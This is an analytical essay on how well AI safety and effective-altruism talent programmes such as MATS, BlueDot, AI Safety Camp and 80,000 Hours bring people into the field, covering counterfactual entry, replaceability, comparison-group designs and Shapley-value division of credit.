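There is much less evidence on policy staff than on researchers. AE Studio's survey was for technical AI safety researchers. ARENA trains engineers, and MATS was still only planning to support governance mentors after its winter 2023–24 programme. Open Philanthropy's surveys included policy staff, but the published results pool them with everyone else. MATS Research spoke to some people who hire for governance roles, though fewer than for technical roles, and they talked about what they wanted in candidates, not where their existing staff had come from.

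The origins of advocacy, policy and governance staff are the hardest to trace, and this matters more as the field's priorities change. In February 2026, 58 people attending a summit on existential risk run by the Centre for Effective Altruism each chose up to three areas that they thought most needed extra resources. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14, while advocacy, policy and governance were among the most popular choices. If funders agree, the workforce will grow fastest in those areas.

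Policy jobs also attract scrutiny that research jobs mostly escape, because the public has an interest in who pays the people advising its government. In 2023, Politico reported on fellows working on AI in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded. Journalists have good reason to examine funding, and it is usually the easiest thing to document. But the funding for a post does not by itself show where its holder was recruited or what they believe.

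Ana, Ben and Chloe are hypothetical congressional aides. Ana has a doctorate in political science, found her fellowship on a university careers page, and thinks talk of human extinction is overblown. A foundation with ties to EA pays her salary. Ben became worried about AI in a student EA group and still thinks it could kill everyone, but he got his job through an ordinary application and taxpayers pay his salary. Chloe belonged to the same student group as Ben and has the same fellowship as Ana, but she now thinks job losses are the more serious problem.

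Counting by funding links Ana and Chloe to EA, counting by recruitment links Ben and Chloe, and counting by belief links only Ben. Recruitment is the right measure of where the workforce came from, so Ben and Chloe count. Ana's funding may matter a good deal to anyone worried about private influence over legislation, and it may even be why she works on AI, but EA didn't introduce her to the subject or persuade her of its usual conclusions.

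Fellowships are the obvious place to look for better policy data. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs one for researchers, Horizon places people in Washington, and Talos prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. The most natural measure of their success is how many fellows go on to jobs in the field, but that number doesn't show how many of them came through EA. To show this, fellowships would have to ask applicants how they first became interested in AI policy, and report the answers both for everyone who applied and for those who later got jobs.

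Policy recruits may come from a different pool than researchers. Among 719 applicants to two MATS programmes in 2024, governance was the research interest that skewed most towards women, which MATS tentatively attributed to the number of women with humanities backgrounds. In the 2024 EA Survey, women were more likely than men to have first heard of EA through a personal contact or a group, and less likely to have heard of it through LessWrong. Together, these findings are only weak evidence that EA groups supply more of the policy staff than of the researchers, because the two surveys covered different people and applicants to a mostly technical programme are a poor guide to who works in government.

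Employers told MATS Research that the main gap among governance candidates was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong applicants didn't know which agencies existed or how a legislature differed from the executive. The interviewees thought that people learned these things by working in government, and that reading was a poor substitute. A good candidate therefore needs to understand both AI risk and government, and will often have learned about them in different places. An official might have learned about AI risk on an EA-funded course and about legislation during six years on a committee's staff. She would probably name the course if a survey asked how she got into AI safety, but the committee job if it asked how she got into government.

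## How many would have entered the field anyway

An official who credits an EA-funded course with her interest in AI safety might never have thought about the subject without it, or she might have read about AI in a newspaper a year later and ended up in the same job. Nobody can observe what she would have done otherwise, so evaluators rely on the official's own guess, a staff member's guess, or the careers of similar people who didn't take the course. Almost all the published estimates for AI safety programmes are based on guesses.

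### New entrants, earlier starts and better work

To make the comparison exact, suppose that a person's career in AI safety ends in year E whatever happens. With the programme, she starts in year T₁ and does work worth q₁ a year. Without it, she would have started in year T₀ and done work worth q₀ a year. The programme's effect on her is

q₁(E − T₁) − q₀(E − T₀)

which is the same as

q₀(T₀ − T₁) + (q₁ − q₀)(E − T₁)

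The left-hand term is acceleration, the extra years she gets by starting sooner. The right-hand term is better preparation, the improvement in her work over her whole career. If she would never have entered the field, T₀ equals E and the sum is q₁(E − T₁), her entire career.

Take an invented programme with 100 alumni in AI safety, each of whom has a ten-year career there. Thirty would never have entered without it, 40 entered a year early, and it made no difference to the other 30. The programme added

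(30 × 10) + (40 × 1) + (30 × 0) = 340 person-years

The 100 alumni will do 1,000 person-years of work, and counting alumni would credit the programme with all of it. A survey would also overstate the programme's effect, because 70% of the alumni could truthfully say that it had made a difference to their careers, which is about twice the share of their work that it added.

Most of the 340 person-years come from the 30 people who would never have entered the field otherwise, so mistakes about them affect the total most. If ten of them would have entered two years later, the total drops by 80, to 260. If ten of the 40 accelerated people would have started on the same day anyway, it drops by only 10. Better preparation could also matter. If it made the 30 unaffected people 10 percent more productive, it would add another 30 person-years, compared with 40 from all the acceleration.

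The relative value of these effects depends on how soon you expect AI to transform the world. Someone who expects it in three years might count only the work done in those years. The new entrants then contribute 90 person-years and the accelerated ones still contribute 40, so acceleration makes up 31 percent of the total instead of 12 percent. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, takes roughly this view. He says MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, and doesn't aim to be the sole reason anyone gets hired.

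### Three career stories

Along with her survey figures, Bergal published accounts of how particular people came to work on AI risk. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, joined the EA group at Oxford and argued about AI safety with friends there. Brewer guesses that having those people around led to taking the subject seriously about six months sooner. Brewer adds that this acceleration led to a summer fellowship. A student who became interested six months later might have missed that summer's applications and lost a year.

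Julian Hazell, also at Coefficient Giving, says he "probably would've eventually found [his] way into AI governance work regardless", but that a career grant from his current employer and a fellowship at GovAI made him useful much faster. This sounds like a mix of earlier entry and better preparation, though he doesn't say how much of each.

Adam Kaufman comes closest to being a new entrant. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety group, where he made most of his close friends. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, where Kaufman now works. He thinks the community was probably necessary for him to consider such a career seriously, and that without the group he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. But he might have entered the field anyway. He had thought since he was young that superintelligence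 would be frightening, and the improvements in language models that made him more worried would have happened without the group.

Bergal says the testimonials are to some extent cherry-picked. She chose people whose work she thinks valuable, and Hazell's remark comes from a set of endorsements of her argument. Brewer and Hazell also work for the funder whose programmes they praise. So the stories are good evidence that all three effects happen, but almost no evidence of how often. Even so, people picked to illustrate success readily say they were hurried along. Another of them, Max Nadeau, calls a 2022 workshop "a major acceleration to my career".

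### Posts that somebody else would have filled

Even if we knew that Kaufman would have become a software engineer without the Harvard group, we wouldn't know what the group added to AI safety, because Redwood might have hired somebody else.

Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that placing somebody in a job makes the field bigger only if that person wouldn't otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Otherwise, the programme has only moved a person around. Sempere's seven applicants for one post are the extreme case, since any of them could do the job equally well.

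Real candidates differ in quality, so the loss is usually partial. If a recruit does work worth 10 units a year and the runner-up would have done 8, the employer gains 2. The runner-up may then take another AI safety job and displace a third person, who goes back to web development. In that case the field's headcount is unchanged, and its gain is the difference in quality between the recruit and the person who left.

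Suppose that 15 of the 30 new entrants in the invented programme took posts that other people would have filled 80 percent as well, and that those other people then left the field. The 15 add 30 person-years instead of 150, and the programme's total drops from 340 to 220. This adjustment is bigger than most that evaluators argue about, and alumni can't see it because they rarely know who would have been hired instead.

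The discount may not apply everywhere, because a post may sit empty for months, or the employer may hire nobody if the best applicant withdraws. Organisations in a young field also create jobs around particular people. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI safety company he founded, "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Somebody had given him a copy of *Superintelligence* in 2015, and he had trained for this work for years before he joined MATS. The programme therefore probably did little to bring Hobbhahn into the field, but it may have done a lot to create jobs there for other people.

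How much the discount matters depends on what the field is short of. Thomas-Walters cites the spring 2026 review of hiring, which found shortages of senior mentors, experienced operators, fieldbuilders and grantmakers. Most fellowships produce junior researchers, who are the easiest recruits to replace if the review is right.

Direct evidence would have to come from employers. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation that comes close to addressing this, 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer hadn't otherwise been considering the person it hired. This is useful, but the employer may have been considering somebody else just as good. In a reply to a reader, she suggests asking hiring managers who else was in the final set and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. These questions are easy to ask, and an employer can answer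 them on the day of the hire, before the details are forgotten.

### Asking people what they would have done

Evidence on whether people would have entered the field anyway usually comes from the participants. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy told respondents it would ask about counterfactuals and replaceability, including whether "another event" would have had a similar impact. None of the four published measures uses those answers, so the rankings reflect only reported influence.

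MATS has published more than most programmes. Kidd quotes figures from a report about two years old, in which 78 percent of alumni who responded to a survey said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10 percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Thomas-Walters objects that the 78 percent combines "possibly" with "probably", that only 46 percent of alumni responded, and that there is no comparison group. The question was also about a paper rather than entry into the field, so someone who would have worked in the field anyway, writing a different safety paper elsewhere, could have answered "probably".

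In the same report, 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, which she thinks may be the most significant result. She argues that such people are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be attributing to its program outcomes that reflect whom it selects. The concern is reasonable, but the figure doesn't establish it. Someone willing to work unpaid for a mentor might still have been unable to find one without MATS, and that willingness depends on savings as well as determination.

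MATS ran a newer alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents, and asked how the programme had helped. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The accompanying analysis concludes that connections and validation matter most, which is true if you add the last three answers together, although skills were the most common single answer. The distinction matters for replaceability because a researcher who has learned to run better experiments adds something to the field wherever she works, while a stronger CV may only help her beat another applicant, unless it also helps employers choose the right person. The analysis cautions that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, so the results should be read as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

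80,000 Hours has been trying to measure its effect on people's careers for longer than any of the training programmes. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) covers 107 people who had made significant changes to their career plans. Thirty-nine of them were "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and they expected to give more than £2.5 million over the next three years. They attributed £700,000 of that, about 28 percent, to 80,000 Hours. So even though these users had every reason to be grateful, they thought most of their giving would have happened anyway. However, donations are easier to split than careers, and very few of these people were heading into AI safety.

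The organisation then moved to a single count across all careers. In *Has 80,000 Hours justified its costs?*, 80,000 Hours reported just over 1,500 "impact-adjusted" plan changes, a total in which staff gave some changes much more weight than others. A forum reader asked what the counterfactual was. Many of the most valued changes were moves into jobs at EA organisations with competitive hiring, so the reader thought the real gain was the difference between the person hired and the next best candidate. 80,000 Hours replied that it first guessed the counterfactual for every case and then investigated the crucial ones in depth, since the top 5 percent accounted for much of the impact. It conceded that each case was debatable.

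80,000 Hours changed its measures again in 2019. It now counts people who took a different job or graduate course if there was at least a 30 percent chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 met this standard. The expected number of careers changed would be about 80 if all 266 were right at the threshold, and 266 only if every case was certain. The threshold is a sensible way to exclude people who just enjoyed the podcast, but the result doesn't show that 80,000 Hours changed 266 careers. The 266 also cover every problem area, so the AI safety figure is smaller.

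Self-reports are valuable because the person knows things no one else does. Kaufman, for example, knows how close he was to giving up. But he has experienced only one of the two careers he is comparing, and he knows how it turned out. He remembers the retreat where he met his future boss, but not the three other meetings that might have led to the same job, because they never took place. This probably biases people towards saying that a programme was decisive. Pride may bias them the other way, since it is more flattering to think they were bound for an important career all along.

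### Looking up what participants did next

An evaluator can record what people were doing before a programme and check again afterwards, instead of relying on alumni to describe the effect. The clearest example is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, published in June 2024. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers, and the course cost roughly £440 a student. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. They later searched for everyone online and sent a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were working on it more or less full time. BlueDot reports this as 37 percent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 percent.

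People quote the increase of 105, but BlueDot doesn't claim credit for all of it. When they applied, 85 of the 105 said they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned another career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of those 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, although it rounds this up to all 20 in its conclusion.

The 20 new entrants are 6 percent of the students. Dividing the cost of the course among them gives about £7,500 each, which would still be very cheap for a career. BlueDot reports that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, but doesn't estimate by how much. If all 105 stay for ten years and the course let the 85 start six months early, it added about 240 of their 1,050 person-years of work. If it let them start two years early, it added 370.

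The strength of this design is that applicants wrote down their plans before the course, so later events couldn't influence their answers. But many people who say in January that they want to work in AI safety are doing something else two years later, and some of the 85 would surely have been among them. People applying to an AI safety course also have a reason to sound interested in AI safety careers. So 20 could be too low as well as too high, and staff can't tell which from a CV and a survey response.

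The timing is also a problem, because ChatGPT came out between the application forms and the follow-up, and the field was growing fast. A good number of the people interested enough to apply for an alignment course in 2022 would have gone into AI safety by 2024 without one. To get some idea of how many, BlueDot could still look up the careers of the 108 applicants to whom it made no offer. If 10 percent of them had gone into the field, the course would look very effective, but if 30 percent had, it would look more like a good way of finding people who would have entered anyway.

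AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers in small research teams for a few weeks, commissioned an outside evaluation from Arb Research. *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* uses several methods to estimate the programme's effect, and the results differ considerably. The evaluators tracked 101 participants from three camps and found that 21 (21 percent) had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards, not counting the camp project. They call this the optimistic figure. Excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left 8 participants, or 8 percent, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

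The evaluators also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies. Four respondents (17 percent) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the share falls to 4 out of 249, or 1.6 percent. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 13. The evaluators settled on 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

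The 8 percent figure has errors in both directions. It would exclude a machine learning student who switched to safety because of the camp, since that student had already done AI research. Somebody who published an AI paper after the camp might have been planning it for years, and the evaluators say the camp draws people who are already interested. Counting publications also misses anyone who went into policy or operations.

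The evaluation put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. Sam Holton, who led it, had expected virtually everyone to be on the path to AI safety already, and was surprised by how many owed their position to the camp. In a later comment, Holton assumed that each new researcher would do ten years of quality-adjusted work, which at $30,000 each gives 333 researcher-years per million dollars. If the camp had only brought these people into the field two years earlier than they would have entered anyway, a million dollars would buy 67 researcher-years.

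The organisers paid for the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin disclose that Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp. One of them, Gavin Leech, appears in the report as the typical researcher the camp produces. According to one of the organisers, Holton had no connection with the camp. The report also publishes the 1.6 percent figure, which is evidence that it was not written to flatter the client.

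Other programmes have traced their alumni without estimating what they would have done otherwise. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 people from nine fellowships and provisionally finds that about 80 percent are still working in AI safety. Clay had no formal definition of "working in AI safety" when he produced the figure, and he asked for collaborators to study counterfactual impact.

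Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and runs a large mentoring programme called SPAR, identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It used an AI agent to search for past participants, and its staff checked each result. Kairos thinks it was mainly responsible for a large fraction of the 80, because many had dealt with no other programme and because it surveys people before and after. Having dealt with no other programme is weak evidence, though. Someone who reads about AI risk in the news and picks one fellowship from a list has also dealt with only one programme, but would have picked another if that one hadn't existed.

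News events now draw more people to the field than they used to. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos says that many applicants mention recent events such as the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More of the people drawn by such events would enter the field without a programme, so an estimate from the 2022 cohorts will overstate the same programme's effect today. The programmes may still affect which of those people find useful work.

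### Comparing people who got in with people who didn't

A comparison group shows what happens to similar people who don't attend the programme. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 training programmes had published, among them MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Horizon and Talos. None had published a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. She found some of the strongest claims, such as Talos's report that 58 of its 83 alumni had gone on to work in its field, in recruitment posts and fundraising appeals.

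Unpublished work may be better. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and has never shared those investigations. Outsiders can't tell whether they used a comparison group, and the funder has an interest in defending its own record.

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. If a programme scores its applicants and accepts everyone above 70, people who scored 71 and people who scored 69 are nearly the same, except that only the first group took part. Any difference in how many of them work in AI safety 18 months later is probably due to the programme. The programmes already hold the scores, and job histories are mostly public.

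The design works only if scores near the cutoff are close to arbitrary, and there is some evidence that they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers twice. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings shifted with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

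An organiser at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that the comparison covers the wrong people. In their experience, the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and no rejected applicant resembles those three. When another reader raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference for marginal applicants. Both could be right, because adding one year to a brilliant researcher's career may be worth more than adding ten to an average one's. In that case, a programme could be worth running for its small effect on exceptional participants, which a near-miss study would never detect.

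Replaceability causes a different problem. Suppose 50 people get into a fellowship and 50 just miss. Eighteen months later, 30 of the fellows and 20 of the others are working in AI safety, so the fellowship appears to have added ten people. But if only 50 jobs were available to these 100 people, the fellows may have taken five that the others would have had. Without the fellowship, 25 people from each group would have been working in the field. A study comparing the two groups would correctly show that the fellowship helped its fellows, even though it added nobody to the field.

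Near-misses, the applicants MATS narrowly rejects, also apply to other programmes. If half of them join another fellowship, comparing them with MATS participants measures what MATS adds over other fellowships, which could be close to zero even if fellowships as a whole are essential. Following up only people rejected by every programme would avoid this problem, but those people would no longer be near-misses.

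Sample size is a more practical obstacle. A simple comparison needs nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if 60 percent of fellows and 40 percent of near-misses enter the field. If the figures are 50 and 40 percent, it needs nearly 400 in each group. ARENA takes about 30 people at a time, so it would have to pool its results with other programmes. MATS is better placed because it turned down several hundred serious candidates for its summer 2026 cohort alone. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the final stage and roughly 120 received offers.

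A reader with experience in global health went further and suggested that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round. Kidd replied that volunteer mentors pick the fellows and wouldn't agree to a lottery, and that results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He added that MATS can't accept a weaker cohort when AI is perhaps only a few years from matching human abilities. The point about mentors is strong, but the argument from urgency is weaker, because a programme that expects to run for several more years has time to use the results, and checking what happened to applicants it narrowly rejected in the past wouldn't affect any cohort. After the exchange, ML4Good published an impact assessment and said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

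One evaluation of an EA conference did have a comparison group. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people attending EAGxAustralia 2023 before the conference and six months after it, along with people on the mailing list who did not attend, and compared how much each group changed (difference-in-differences). They used 20 numerical measures, including how many friends people had in EA, how high a priority they gave AI risk and when they had last applied for a job at an EA organisation. The only significant difference was in donations, which they attributed to a badly timed question. They say they can rule out effects larger than about 20 percent on most measures.

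This study tempers the 2023 survey's praise for such conferences but doesn't contradict it. Only 78 people completed both surveys. One reader calculated that the study had a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it seemed to observe, and would have needed about 200 people in each group for an 80 percent chance. If a conference transforms one attendee in ten, the sample contained about four such people. Attendees also started with an average of 12.9 friends in EA, compared with 4.9 for the others, so many of them may have had their life-changing conference years before. And the study measured involvement in EA, which is a poor proxy for working in AI safety.

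| Evaluation | Design | Main result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, 2022 course | Careers before and after, with staff judgement | 105 more people in AI safety, of whom about 20 are probably new entrants | No |
| Arb Research, AI Safety Camp | Publication records and a survey | 5–10% of participants are new researchers | No |
| MATS alumni survey, quoted by Kidd | Self-report | 78% said their publication possibly or probably depended on MATS | No |
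| Kairos, 2026 | Tracing past participants | About 80 in full-time roles | No |
| Fodor and Tidmarsh, EAGxAustralia | Surveys of attendees and non-attendees, six months apart | No credible change in EA involvement | Yes |

BlueDot's 20 out of 342 (about 6 percent) and Arb's 5 to 10 percent are similar, which is mildly encouraging. Both figures describe short introductory programmes for people who mostly had an interest already, and both depend on staff or evaluators judging from the outside whose life had changed. Neither figure can be applied to a student group that someone joins at 18 with no opinion about AI. The share of members who ever enter the field is presumably lower there, and the share of those entrants who would not have done so without the group may well be higher.

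### People put off, drawn away or sent the wrong way

All these estimates include only gains. Arb states that it assumed AI Safety Camp had no negative effects on its participants or the field, and the other evaluations leave out losses, which amounts to the same assumption. A recruiting effort can lose people in at least three ways, and each needs its own counterfactual.

Community building can put off people who would otherwise have joined the field. Bergal lists this among the harms that capacity building can do, along with misrepresenting ideas to the public and empowering people who make the field worse. Suppose the invented programme also alienated ten people who would have entered AI safety on their own and stayed for ten years. The field would lose 100 person-years, and the total would drop from 340 to 240. Those ten people wouldn't appear in any list of alumni, and a survey of people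 in the field could at most reach those who were annoyed but stayed.

The obvious case to study is the collapse of FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of EA's best-known donors. Some students who might have gone to an EA meeting in 2022 presumably wanted nothing to do with the movement in 2023. The seven people who apparently named FTX's philanthropic arm in the 2023 survey count as a gain, but the results don't show how many people walked away. Bergal counts Bankman-Fried's actions as a substantial negative but guesses that groups concerned with catastrophic risks have done much more good than harm overall. She calls this a personal judgement and says she has heard arguments against it, which she doesn't go into.

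To find out how many people the field lost because of the FTX scandal, someone would have to survey those who stayed away, for instance everyone who signed up to a student group's mailing list in autumn 2022 and never came back. Even then, a student who avoided EA after the scandal might have joined an AI safety group or a university lab instead, in which case the field lost little or nothing.

Recruitment can also take people from other valuable work. A reader of Bergal's post asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI whatever their skills. One reply agreed that the move doesn't make sense for everyone, but pointed to two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. A doctor who switches adds one person to the AI safety workforce,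 but whether the world gains depends on what her patients lose and who takes over her old job. The multiplier argument depends on that net gain, which headcounts don't measure.

Critics object most strongly that the same programmes train people who go on to make AI more powerful. In *Agrippa's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Agrippa complained of constantly meeting "capabilities researchers and AI salespeople" in a community that had supposedly agreed such work was bad. When Kairos announced $50 million of new funding from Coefficient Giving, a reader asked how Kairos would make sure its trainees didn't help AI companies move faster.

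An organiser of a university AI safety group answered that Kairos screens applicants carefully for whether they care about AI going well. The organiser also argued that training one capabilities researcher by accident for every safety researcher would probably still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety. If there are nine capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, adding one of each doubles the safety side and increases the capabilities side by 11 percent. The critic objected that if what matters is how much time the world has to prepare, an 11 percent increase in capabilities work is bad whatever happens to the ratio, and that some safety research makes AI products easier to sell.

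Replaceability also applies to the former fellows who took jobs building more capable AI. Those jobs pay very well and attract many applicants, so a company that failed to hire a former fellow would probably have hired someone nearly as good. That reduces the harm, but the same argument reduces the benefit of the programme's safety researchers, who also compete for jobs. The reduction could be smaller for safety researchers if good candidates are scarcer in their field, which data from employers could test.

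The published records also don't show how many people have gone this way. In the 2025 MATS survey, 50 to 100 percent of respondents from each recent cohort reported working at a leading AI company, and 83 to 100 percent at an AI safety organisation. The categories evidently overlap, some cohorts had only a handful of respondents, and the table doesn't separate a company's safety teams from its other teams. Readers of Clay's dataset asked for that breakdown. Programmes that already look up their alumni one by one could record which team each person works on.

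## Dividing credit when several programmes influenced the same person

Even if every programme that recruits for AI safety accurately counted the people who would not have entered the field without it, the counts could add up to far more people than the programmes brought in between them. Someone who needed a student group, a conference, a course and a fellowship to get her job would correctly appear in all four counts.

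Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, compares this to a problem at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate teams estimated the deaths from each disease. A staff member added up the estimates for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country and found that the total exceeded the number of deaths there from all causes. Savoie worried that five EA organisations could each be necessary for the same achievement and, without any dishonesty, claim 500 percent of it between them. If four organisations each spend $500 persuading the same person to donate $1,000, each can report raising two dollars for every dollar spent, although together they have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

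Costs per recruit can mislead in the same way. Sempere imagines four parties who must each spend $5,000 to save a single life. Each can truthfully say that it saves a life for $5,000, but saving another one would cost $20,000. BlueDot's course cost about £7,500 for each new entrant, but that figure leaves out whatever a student group spent on getting the same people to apply.

### Who could claim Ryan Kidd

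Ryan Kidd of MATS has given an unusually full account of how he came to work on AI safety. In Asya Bergal's summary, he read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at school, but didn't expect very capable AI any time soon. Kidd lists himself as an organiser of the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021, during his physics doctorate. He came across AI risk again through EA in about 2020, and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to human survival, turned his attention from nuclear winter to AI. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully to two research organisations, joined the MATS pilot and attended Icecone, a 2022 workshop in Berkeley. He then sent a MATS organiser a document on improving the programme, and they invited him to help run it.

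Bergal asked Kidd what had mattered most, and he listed seven things in order of importance.

| Influence, in Kidd's order | What he says it did | Who could count him |
|---|---|---|
| 1. University EA group | Introduced him to AI safety and taught him to manage projects | The group and its supporters |
| 2. *The Precipice* | Convinced him that he should work on AI risk now | Toby Ord |
| 3. Icecone | Brought him over from Australia to meet experts and funders | The workshop's organisers |
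| 4. Harry Potter fan fiction | Gave him a sense of responsibility and led him to LessWrong | Yudkowsky, LessWrong |
| 5. MATS online reading group | Introduced him to the ideas of several alignment researchers | MATS |
| 6. Application to the Center on Long-Term Risk | Introduced him to ideas that shaped his later work | The Center, which turned him down |
| 7. MATS research phase | Gave him time to think and read | MATS |

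There is no sign that all these organisations claim credit for Kidd's career, but each could make a case for doing so. If all seven influences were necessary, each would have a counterfactual impact of one career, so their impacts would add up to seven careers.

The measures used elsewhere would also give different results for Kidd. He took AI Safety Fundamentals but didn't include it in his ranking, so an alumni count would include him while a survey of influences would give the course no credit. BlueDot took over the course, and its description of a podcast episode about him, BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, attributes his change of career to discovering EA during his doctorate. If Kidd had given his top four influences in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, MATS, the programme he now runs, would have received no credit.

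### Working out the shares

If a recruit needed both a student group and a course, each has a counterfactual impact of one person, and the sum is two.

If instead she went to both programmes but either one alone would have led her to the same job, each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and so the sum is zero. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented separately at about the same time. The world would still have had calculus if only one of them had invented it.

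The Shapley value gives the group and the course half the credit each, whether she needed both or either would have been enough. It averages each programme's contribution over the two possible orders, group then course and course then group. The second programme brings her into the field if she needed both, and the first does if either was enough. Each programme comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets half.

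Three parties can be arranged in six orders. Suppose the recruit needed the group and either a course or a grant to study on her own.

| Order of arrival | What completes the path |
|---|---|
| Group, course, grant | Course |
| Group, grant, course | Grant |
| Course, group, grant | Group |
| Grant, group, course | Group |
| Course, grant, group | Group |
| Grant, course, group | Group |

The group therefore gets 2/3 of the credit, and the course and the grant get 1/6 each. The credit for Mira's career is divided the same way, except that the course was indispensable, so it gets the 2/3.

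In this example, the counterfactual impact is one for the group and zero for both the course and the grant. These figures happen to add up to the right total, which makes them look more trustworthy than they are. A funder who cancelled both the course and the grant because each scored zero would lose the recruit.

Programmes often bring people in sooner rather than making the whole difference. Suppose a recruit who meets both the group and the course will do ten years' work in AI safety. With only the group she would have done nine, with only the course eight, and with neither four. Together the programmes added six years. The group's counterfactual impact is 10 − 8 = 2 years and the course's is 10 − 9 = 1 year, so half the gain is missing from the sum. The Shapley values are

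Group: ½ × [(9 − 4) + (10 − 8)] = 3.5 years

Course: ½ × [(8 − 4) + (10 − 9)] = 2.5 years

and these do add up to six. The other four years belong to neither programme, because she would have worked them anyway. Choosing the Shapley value doesn't spare anyone the hard question of the previous section, since an evaluator who guesses wrongly about those four years will divide up the wrong amount.

### The case for Shapley values

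Sempere argues for the Shapley value because it alone meets four conditions for a good division of credit. The shares should add up to the total, interchangeable parties should get equal shares, a party that never makes a difference should get nothing, and it shouldn't matter who came first. (Formally, the last condition is that a party's shares in two separate projects should add up to its share in the two combined.)

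For recruitment, it is attractive to divide credit in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the programmes. Otherwise a fellowship could take the student group for granted, because the group had already done its work when the applicant arrived, and claim credit for her whole career. The group could make the same claim by arguing that fellowships would have existed anyway and lacked only applicants.

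Sempere also thinks that judging projects by counterfactual impact leads people to choose worse ones. In his example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or separately fund two $1,000 projects that produce 10 units each. Each can claim a counterfactual impact of 15 for the joint project, because it needs both their donations, but only 10 for a separate project. If each tries to maximise their own counterfactual impact, they may choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate projects.

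*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an earlier defence of the ordinary method, argues that the mistake is to add the separate impacts together. If three parties are each necessary for a $1 million donation, each has a counterfactual impact of $1 million. Their joint impact has to be measured against a world without any of the three, whereas each separate figure is measured against a world without just one of them. In the discussion below the paper, the author replies to the example of Alice and Bob that Alice could do even better by persuading Bob to coordinate, and that a proper calculation of her impact would include this.

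That reply is correct, but it requires Alice to model how everyone else would respond. Programmes usually don't do this in their impact reports, so Sempere's example is a fair warning about the calculations they actually make.

### What a funder needs to know

The most serious objection to Shapley values is that a funder can't tell from them whether to close a programme. In the two simplest stories, the group got half the credit whether the recruit needed both programmes or only one. But a funder who closed the group would lose her only if she needed both.

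| Question | What to calculate | If she needed both | If either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do we lose by closing only the group? | The group's counterfactual impact | 1 person | 0 people |
| What do we lose by closing both? | The counterfactual impact of the pair | 1 person | 1 person |
| How should the two divide the credit? | The Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

Someone who wants to know how much of the workforce EA community building produced should use the middle row, but apply it to all of community building instead of the pair. A funder choosing its next grant should use the top row, adjusted for the size of the grant, because most grants change a programme's size somewhat rather than determine whether it exists.

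Shapley values can also lead to bad decisions when other people's choices are already fixed. If Bob has irrevocably paid his $1,000 towards the joint project, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units, or fund something else and produce 10. If she compared her original Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she would choose the worse option. She can avoid this by treating Bob's payment as given and leaving him out of the calculation, but with only one party left, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact.

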